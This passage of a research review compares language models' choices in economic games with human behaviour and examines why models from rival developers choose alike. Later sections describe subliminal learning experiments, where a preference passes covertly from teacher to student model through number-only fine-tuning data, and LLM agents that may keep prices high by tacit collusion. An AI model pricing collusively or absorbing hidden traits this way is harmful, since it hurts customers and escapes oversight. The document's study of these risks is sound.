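These two results are compatible because a model can respond to others' generosity as strongly as people do and still contribute more and more, if it starts from a higher base. Suppose every player contributes a + b × (the others' average in the last round), where a is the base. The group will settle at a/(1 − b). If b is 0.6, contributions shrink towards nothing when a is 0, settle at 10 of the 20 tokens when a is 4, and climb to 20 when a is 8.

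In Bin Tareaf's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, none of the twelve models fell within the 20% to 50% range of average cooperation that human studies report. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two at most 7%.

Model groups came closer to human groups when they had to settle on a shared name. In each round of this game, two of 24 agents met and each proposed one of ten names. Ten of the twelve models settled on a single name for the whole group, as human groups do, but five of them agreed in every one of the first twenty meetings. When each agent saw the names in its own order, these five still reached a common name after 75 to 129 meetings, compared with about 2,000 in a standard simulation of agents without favourites. The models reached the human outcome mainly because copies of the same model preferred the same name from the start, much as they favour the same answers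 to open questions.

### When the rules change

Bin Tareaf also ran the public goods game with punishment. After each round, an agent could spend points to take points from another, and each point it spent removed three. This option raised contributions in the human experiment used for comparison. It lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53% of the endowment, and did not significantly raise them in any.

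Agents running the median model bought punishment in 97% of runs, and contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on it. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Some of the others had little room to improve, since four models already contributed at least 97% in the last round without punishment. That can explain why their contributions didn't rise, but not why other models' contributions collapsed.

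Changing a game's payoffs can show whether a model is working out its choice or repeating a familiar result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points, making rejection the better choice for any offer below 40.

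Rejecting an offer earned 40 points, and only one model, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, set its threshold for accepting offers correctly. Qwen3 32B followed the usual human threshold. It rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than if it had rejected them. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs changed so that cooperating always earned more, Qwen3 32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of the last rounds. It had no reason to defect at the end, although players in the ordinary game often do.

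Models sometimes played differently after changes in presentation that shouldn't matter. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Only 8 of the 71 changes in presentation had a significant effect, compared with about half of the changes in content, such as giving the agents a selfish persona.

People also react strongly to whether they will meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with a human experiment in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated. Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners, while Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. This evidence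 is weak because the models are old and the changing partners were actually a single agent without memory, but the near-constant cooperation of Qwen and Gemma fits Bin Tareaf's results.

Teo found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end of the game was uncertain than when it was fixed. When the end was fixed, the model still contributed in the last round at all but one temperature. People cut their contributions somewhat at that point, and several of the larger models in Affonso's study stopped cooperating altogether.

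### How many steps ahead players think

Theories of limited reasoning sort players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically. A level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 should pick about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15, with the picks approaching zero as the levels rise.

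People in the original experiment guessed about 37 on average, with guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. In a 2025 study that Teo cites, frontier models guessed about 18, so they either reasoned further than people did or expected others to reason further. Teo's Qwen models each concentrated on one or two numbers. The largest model answered 44.4, two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, at every temperature. Raising the temperature of the other models mostly scattered their answers around one number and didn't produce the mixture of levels found among people. Pooling different models and settings worked better, increasing the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

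Many games can't distinguish players who think many steps ahead. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) introduces games that can, and uses them to test four models up to ten levels deep. The practical concern is that a player who reasons further can exploit one who stops earlier, possibly a person.

The 11–20 money request game measures how many steps of reasoning a player takes. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. A request of 17 therefore suggests three steps of reasoning.

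In equilibrium, players have to vary their requests. Asking for n earns n + 20 × p(n + 1) on average, where p(n + 1) is the chance that the other player asks for one more. Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other request that players use must also earn 20 on average. Players therefore ask for 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and for 15 the remaining 25% of the time. Two such players make the same request only 20% of the time, while copies that always ask for the same number never earn the bonus.

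Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had eight models from early 2024 play this game 1,000 times each and compared them with the 108 people in the original experiment. No model's distribution of requests matched the human one. People most often asked for 17. The more advanced models mostly asked for 20 or 19, except GPT-3.5, whose requests varied more than people's.

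The models also responded to rule changes differently from people. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People chose 19 more often in this variant and reasoned less deeply overall, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their choices and GPT-3.5 switched to 12. In another variant, asking for any amount below 20 cost the same. People's choices barely changed, while GPT-3.5's and Claude 3 Sonnet's changed markedly.

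Some models misunderstood the 11–20 game. Both Claude models sometimes thought the bonus was for asking for one shekel more than the other player. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the rules of well-known experiments, the models got the beauty contest right 75–100% of the time and the 11–20 game almost never. Familiarity may therefore partly explain why the models did better in the beauty contest.

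Bin Tareaf's newer models did better in one case, where the distance between Qwen3 models' choices and people's fell steadily with size, from 0.637 for the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.062 for the 32-billion one. This is the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the range of possible requests, so the largest model's requests would have to move by only about half a shekel on average to match the human pattern. Based on the published human distribution, a program that always asks for 17 would score about 0.15, better than every scored model except the largest Qwen3. That model didn't resemble people in every game, since it contributed nothing by the end of the public goods game.

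### Predicting people better than other people do

The most favourable comparison for a recent model comes from outside games, in a task where nobody else's choice affects the outcome. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described careers, families and friendships, and varied in income, age at death and other details. People made 29,748 choices, and GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The researchers ran the model before they published the human results, so it couldn't have memorised them.

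The table converts their correlations into agreement rates, which is possible because people chose each story about equally often.

| | Agrees with a random person | Makes the same choice again |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% | 94% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Its choices also varied far less than people's. Two copies of the model would choose the same life at least 92% of the time, compared with 61% for two people.

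The lack of variety is part of the reason for the good predictions. In the same way, a program that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. If a share q of people prefer one of the lives, and q is more than one half, a program that always picks that life has an advantage over a second person of

q − q² − (1 − q)² = (1 − q)(2q − 1),

which is positive unless everyone agrees. If 71% of people choose one of the lives, the program is right 71% of the time, while a second person matches the first only 59% of the time.

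Abdel Haq and colleagues used a statistical model to separate random answers from real differences in preference. People behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time, and in an average pair, 20% of people truly preferred the less popular life. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's true preference an estimated 86% of the time when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, although both estimates are uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

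GPT-5.4 also made trade-offs fairly similar to people's. When it answered directly, without reasoning, the income it would give up for a longer life or an easier job was within 50% of what people would give up. Reasoning improved its predictions of choices but made these valuations less accurate. However, the order of the stories influenced its direct answers about five times as strongly as it influenced people's, and in the opposite direction.

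### Predicting the average effect of an experiment

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on a much larger scale in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had a model simulate the participants' answers and compared the simulated averages between conditions. GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies came out, which makes it less likely that the model was recalling published results.

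An earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different set of effects. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters. A high correlation means that larger predictions tend to go with larger effects, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong, since predictions exactly twice the actual effects would correlate with them perfectly.

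An experimental effect is a difference between two averages, so a simulation can predict it correctly even if the simulated people are all alike. Suppose people rate a policy from 1 to 7, and reading an argument raises their average from 4 to 5. If every simulated person answers 4 without the argument and 5 with it, the predicted effect is exactly right. But the simulation would not show how many people hate the policy, or whether the argument moved everyone a little or a few people a lot. Differences between people can decide the result of a game, because a few selfish players may be enough to make the others stop contributing.

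### What personas and profiles repair

Adding demographic details to the prompt has done little to make models' choices as varied as people's. Gao and colleagues gave their models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 real Americans, but the models' requests in the 11–20 game became no more varied or human-like. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each person's demographic details and answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk and work, but neither meaningfully improved its predictions.

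Descriptions of how a person tends to behave work better. Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 traits such as "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", varying the traits and levels to create different types of player. For each game, they then found the mixture of types that came closest to the human distribution. Mixtures based only on risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust largely reproduced the human spread in most games. The proportions of each type came from this fitting to human data, not from the model.

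They also tried to predict what individuals would do in a game left out of the fitting. The best types' errors were on average 11% larger than those of a machine-learning program trained on other people's choices in that game. Using a randomly chosen person's choice as the guess gave errors 43% larger. These figures slightly overstate the types' accuracy, because they chose the best number of traits for each game after seeing the errors. About a quarter of the 1,734 people they studied individually didn't fit any type closely.

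In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from records of earlier experiments. One model read what each participant had done and rated features of their behaviour from 0 to 10. Another model, with one of these profiles in its prompt, then played new games with different rules. The researchers compared the results with those of different people.

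A score of 100 means a model's choices are as close to the human distribution as a second human sample would be. Zero is the score of a simple baseline, which chooses at random in two of the three kinds of game.

| | Public goods | Bargaining | 11–20 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
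| All features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

In public goods games, the most useful feature was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others behave badly. Bin Tareaf's agents, which kept contributing more, lacked this kind of reaction. In the 11–20 variants, the most useful feature was how closely a person follows the payoffs. A longer profile was never clearly better than the best single feature, and it was clearly worse in bargaining.

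Profiles didn't always carry over to other kinds of game. When Na and colleagues took the feature that worked best in the 11–20 variants and used it in public goods games, the score dropped to −68.0, far worse than with no profile.

The gains were also measured on distributions pooled over many games, which can hide errors in individual games. If people ask for high numbers under one payoff rule and low numbers under another, and a simulation does the reverse, the pooled requests would still match perfectly. When Na and colleagues scored the 11–20 simulations separately for each set of payoffs, the model did better without a profile. Profiles therefore restored much of the human spread in that game but did not improve predictions of how people respond to a particular change in payoffs.

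### Whose behaviour the samples represent

The "people" in these comparisons come from quite specific groups.

| Comparison | Human sample |
|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | MobLab players from more than 35 countries, largely in classrooms and often without pay |
| Bin Tareaf | Mostly university participants in Europe, North America and Israel |
| Teo's public goods game | 96 participants in St. Gallen, Switzerland |
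| Gao and colleagues | 108 players in the original 11–20 experiment |
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | 2,907 Americans recruited online, weighted to resemble the adult population |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Nationally representative samples of Americans |

Only the last two samples represent the adults of a whole country, the United States in both cases. Bin Tareaf notes that the behaviours used as human benchmarks vary substantially between cultures, most clearly in what people offer and reject in the ultimatum game. A model may therefore match people elsewhere better or worse than it matches the average of a European or American student sample.

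## What makes models choose alike

Copies of a model choose alike because they have the same weights. It is harder to explain why models from rival developers, which share no weights, also agree so often. Their training text overlaps, their designs are similar, and their developers put them through similar preference tuning. They may also be converging on the best answer as they improve, and a shared prompt can push different models towards the same choice. Researchers have to change one of these factors and keep the rest fixed to find out what it contributes, but most studies have compared finished models, which differ in all of these ways at once.

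### Developer, architecture and accuracy

The largest comparison of finished models is by Kim and colleagues, who used three sets of data:

- 349 models that answered 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models,
- 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard,
- 20 models that rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

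When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33%. For the CVs, the researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand and measured how strongly two models' departures from those ratings correlated.

They then ran a regression to estimate how strongly each feature of a pair of models is associated with agreement when the other features are held constant. The first row below is for two models of average accuracy from different developers (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures). The other rows show how much each feature adds, in percentage points for the leaderboards.

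| | Hugging Face | HELM | CVs (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 | +0.09 |

On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the developer. On Hugging Face, all three features mattered about equally, and models of similar size also agreed more. The features in each regression together explained 34% to 61% of the variation among pairs.

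These associations can't isolate the effect of training data, because the regressions contain no measure of what text the models were trained on. Two models from one developer probably share training text, but they also share tuning data, code and staff. Many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned versions of someone else's model, so two with the same architecture may have started from the same pretrained weights, and therefore from the same text. Text that nearly every model was trained on, such as the public web, would raise agreement for every pair, so its effect would be part of the starting level and not appear as a difference between pairs. That level is already 27 points above chance on both leaderboards, so the regression leaves most of the excess agreement unexplained.

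Some of that excess also reflects tempting wrong answers and differences in difficulty, as Jo and colleagues argued. Some pairs are hard to explain. On HELM, when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

### Overlapping training text

If models pick up their habits from the same text, rival developers' models should make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's probability of "yes" minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Across the three pairs of models, errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77.

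That sounds like strong evidence of a shared bias, but the same outcome enters both models' errors, and this alone produces a high correlation. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolve as "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each forecaster's guesses have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

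The three models forecast much better than random guessing, so it isn't the right baseline for them. But a correlation of 0.77 is clearly possible without any shared bias. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from people answering these questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

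Spiro also found signs that the models' biases came from people. Among questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models and the human forecasters on Metaculus tended to be biased on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. But this covered only five topics, and the pattern disappeared in the 60 later questions. Spiro suggests that the models may be alike because of overlapping training text, similar preference tuning or similar architecture, but doesn't try to separate these effects.

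In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries and collected 50 free-text answers to each from every model. They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then scored the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers were about as similar to a Qwen model's (0.82) as to GPT-4o's (0.81), and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. The researchers suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote, but they couldn't check this because the developers don't disclose their training data.

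The excess similarity is smaller than Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggests, because their baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, so close similarity is still two to three times as common as the stricter baseline predicts.

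Neither study compared the models with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers mentioned a river, but that metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus, and people might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### A shared starting point

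Experiments on subliminal learning are a controlled test of whether it matters that two models began with the same weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often, although its fine-tuning data didn't mention animals.

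Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. When the student learns to reproduce those numbers, its weights move partly in the teacher's direction, and it picks up the preference too. The same training would move the weights of a model that started from different ones in some other direction. In their experiments, the preference didn't pass between models that had started from different weights.

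In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time. The table covers versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, all trained on the same text. A run counts as a clear transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs |
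|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point makes the transfer stronger and more frequent, but it is not necessary. In a second family of models, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points when the text and the starting weights were both the same, and between 2.1 and 3.4 points when either or both differed, so sharing only one of them helped little.

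The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a preference for wolves while its system prompt called it ChatGPT. The model named wolves 98% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but 1% of the time, less often than before the training, when the prompt called it Qwen. In their experiments, the effect also disappeared when fine-tuning adjusted all of the model's weights rather than just a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did produce it that way in Pythia.

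Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, so preferences could spread between models this way. If several companies trained their models on the output of one popular model, those models might grow more alike even where that output seemed neutral. But these experiments tested favourite animals and similar preferences in fairly small models, and they don't show that any existing agreement on social or moral dilemmas arose this way.

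### Preference tuning

Of the proposed causes, preference tuning has the best controlled evidence. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers recorded which questions each agent got wrong and calculated how strongly the errors of two agents were correlated.

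They convert this correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. Suppose that N forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and that the correlation between any two is ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of M independent forecasts has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average error correlation (ρ) between copies of the same model was 0.68. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ, which is just under 1.5. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Consistent with the formula,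 the simulated markets' accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 copies, while a single copy scored 70%.

To find the source of the correlation, Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from before and after preference tuning. The earlier versions had only learned to imitate example answers. The tuning used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one graders preferred. The model pairs included Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and one released by a Princeton group.

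| Error correlation between copies | Before preference tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The Princeton result is the least reliable, because that model was hardly better than guessing before tuning. But all three rows point the same way, and only the tuning changes within each row, so they are good evidence that preference tuning makes copies of a model err together.

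It is weaker evidence about rival models. If a model gets question i wrong with probability p(i), and two copies answer separately, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)),

where m is the average of p(i) over all questions. Suppose the model is wrong 30% of the time on half of the questions and 70% of the time on the other half. The correlation is 0.04 / 0.25, or 0.16. If tuning just makes the model surer of the answers it already preferred, so that the error rates become 10% and 90%, the correlation rises to 0.64. The model favours the same answers as before, yet the jump is as large as Princeton's. Lowering the temperature has the same kind of effect, and in this study it raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85. Begin and colleagues didn't measure whether models from different developers agreed more after tuning than before it, which is what we would need to know.

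Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that tuning can change what a model says as well as how certain it is. They had models review 742 books, usually ten times each, and scored every book's reviews from 0 (all negative) to 1 (all positive). The table shows the share of books with an average score above 0.95.

| Reviewer | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
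|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, trained only to predict text | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 tuned on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, which also had preference tuning | 82.1% |

All three models have the same pretrained weights, so pretraining data can't explain why some reviewed books less critically than others. The untuned model was nearly as critical as people were. Preference tuning can't fully explain the difference either, because Vicuna had none and still praised nearly half of the books without reservation. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat also come from different developers, who used different tuning examples, so the gap between these two models may have causes other than preference tuning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave almost entirely positive reviews to every book, so models from two developers ended up with the same habit. In the Llama family at least, that habit came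 from tuning.

This kind of narrowing isn't always harmful. Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet 100 easy programming problems. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms than people's did but were more than twice as likely to be correct.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison for games is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a tuned version from the same developer. The researchers gave both versions the record of a real game up to the point where a person had to choose, then recorded the probability each version assigned to the person's options. In bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the base version predicted people's choices better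 in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the tuned version predicted better about four times as often as the base version did.

The tuned versions' predictions for one-shot games were also closer to the Nash equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches models how people ought to play, which helps them predict what people do in a single round but misleads them once players start to reward and punish each other. The prompt format doesn't explain the base versions' advantage in the longer games, because that advantage remained when both versions received identical prompts.

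If tuning pulls every model towards the same textbook answer, it should also pull the models towards each other. The study doesn't test this, because it compares each model only with people. It also treats everything after pretraining as one step, as does Cheung and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1, which traced that model's moral biases to its fine-tuning as a chatbot.

### Rising capability

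Kim et al. and Goel et al. both report that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. This is only an association, and at least two possible explanations don't assume that models become more alike as they improve.

Accurate models tend to be wrong on different questions from weak ones. Weak models get easy questions wrong for many reasons, while strong models mostly miss questions that have a very plausible wrong answer, which other strong models are likely to choose too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. A faulty answer key would also make accurate models look more alike, because all the models that gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

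The second is that the most accurate models also tend to be recent, large and heavily tuned. Kim and colleagues included size and generation in the Hugging Face regression, and neither added much once accuracy was accounted for, but they had no measure of tuning. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, the larger Tulu model was more accurate than the smaller one both before and after preference tuning, yet its copies' errors were slightly less correlated than the smaller model's. One pair of models can't settle the matter, but it shows that higher accuracy doesn't always bring more correlated errors.

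Greater capability should make models choose alike only in dilemmas that have a best answer, which de Melo and colleagues' harmony game had but their repeated prisoner's dilemma did not.

### Prompts

Two agents built on the same model may get very different instructions from their users. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested how much variety this adds. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained on their behalf over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so both gained from any price in between. Each person wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on how well the agents did.

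When people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained on their behalf, the results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Everyone had the same goal, so differences in what people wanted can't explain the variation. The text of the instructions explained about 63% of it. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Using better models made little difference.

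These participants had good reason to write detailed instructions, and the researchers asked them for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations. People who type a single line will add less variety. A wide spread of prices may also partly reflect differences in the writers' skill rather than in their bargaining styles.

When researchers write the prompts themselves, agents can be nearly uniform. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 92% of Claude agents, 100% of Llama agents and 95% of Amazon Nova agents belonged to the same cooperative type. None of the agents was a free rider, a type common in human groups. The experiment didn't vary the agents' personas, so the uniformity could come from the prompt, the training or both.

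Small changes in wording often have little effect on what models choose. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) paired 15 agents in a game where one held money and the other asked for a share. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the share it gave away, and the framing of the prompt explained 0.1%. Without two agents that the researchers had fine-tuned for persuasion, the 47% fell to 29%. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), describing a set of preferences in the prompt changed GPT-4o's average choices in games but didn't make it respond consistently to the payoffs.

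Other rewordings have a clear effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable metaphors that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. In Begin and colleagues' markets, giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as the 0.40 between different models.

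A shared prompt can also make answers correlate by itself. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali found none when the model's answers were drawn independently, but groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt or the same random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). If two companies buy the same prompt template from a vendor, their agents could therefore make the same mistakes.

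### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could separate most of these causes by training models in every combination of two collections of text, two architectures, two sets of starting weights and two sets of preference data. That makes 16 models, and for each of the four ingredients, eight pairs of models would differ only in that ingredient. If the pairs that differ only in their text agree much less often than those that differ only in their preference data, the text matters more.

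The researcher would then give all 16 models and their untuned versions the same social and moral dilemmas, balancing the order of the options and wording each question in several ways. A human sample would answer the same questions. To measure the effect of prompts, the researcher would also run every model with the same large set of instructions written by different people. To control for capability, the researcher could repeat the tests at several points during training and compare models at equal accuracy.

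The analysis would have to separate greater certainty from real convergence. One way is to adjust each model's temperature so that its copies agree equally often before and after tuning. If two different models still agree more after tuning, they have come to favour the same answers.

Some of the necessary models already exist. Tang and colleagues used one collection in which the developers varied the starting weights and the order of the training text, and another in which they varied the text itself. But these models have at most about a billion parameters, probably too few to play a repeated game sensibly, and training 16 large models from scratch would be very expensive.

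A cheaper version would start with capable base models that rival developers have already released. The researcher would tune each model twice, once on preference data shared by all the models and once on data that only that model gets. If rival models agree more after the shared data than after the separate data, the graders' preferences are making them more alike. If agreement rises equally with both kinds of data, the cause is something about tuning in general. This experiment would not settle the role of pretraining text, but it would provide the comparison between developers that Begin and colleagues' study lacks.

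## What correlated choices mean for collusion and markets

Sellers who want to keep prices high have usually had to talk to each other, and competition law mostly targets the talking. If language models choose alike, sellers that leave their pricing to models might get the same high prices without any contact. The argument goes like this:

1. Language models tend to make the same choice when they face the same problem.
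2. Rival firms that delegate a decision to them will therefore make the same choice.
3. By making the same choice, the firms reach a joint outcome, such as a high price, that harms other people.
4. They never agreed to anything, so the law may not apply.

Copies of one model often choose alike, but models from different developers do so much less reliably. Rival firms also give their agents different instructions and data, and people who wrote instructions for bargaining agents got results as varied as those of people who bargained for themselves. The biggest gap in the argument is that choosing alike doesn't necessarily mean charging high prices. Sellers could all charge the lowest price they can afford, which would benefit customers. Whether the law applies depends on how the sellers came to charge the same price.

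### Three ways to reach the same high price

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers whose products are similar and cost 1 to make. If each seller does the best it can against the others' prices, all of them charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 per period. A monopolist who owned all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34.

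In an explicit agreement, the sellers promise each other to charge 2.05. In tacit collusion, they make no promises, but each expects a price war if it cuts its price. Cutting to 1.50 gains a seller 0.14 once, but a price war that ends at 1.33 costs it 0.12 in every later period, so two periods of war outweigh the gain. In parallel conduct from a common cause, the sellers' software responds to the same market in the same way and sets the same price, even if no seller expects anything of the others.

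Two tests help to tell these apart.

| | One seller cuts its price | One seller switches to different software |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The others treat it as a breach | The agreement can continue |
| Tacit collusion | The others cut too | The price holds if the new software also avoids price wars |
| Common cause | The others need not react | The prices are likely to come apart |

A seller could also reason that its rivals are copies of it and will do whatever it does. Suppose it expects all three to follow its cut to 1.50 with probability b, and otherwise to stay at 2.05. Four sellers at 1.50 earn 0.12 each, so it expects to earn 0.34 − 0.22b from cutting. That is less than the 0.20 it earns by not cutting once b is above about 64%. Similarity scores led several models to reason this way and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. This reasoning probably doesn't explain the prices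 in the main pricing experiments, where the prompts leave out what software the rivals use.

### Copies of GPT-4 as price setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The copies were instructed to maximise long-run profit, and their instructions did not mention collusion or describe how demand worked. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92.

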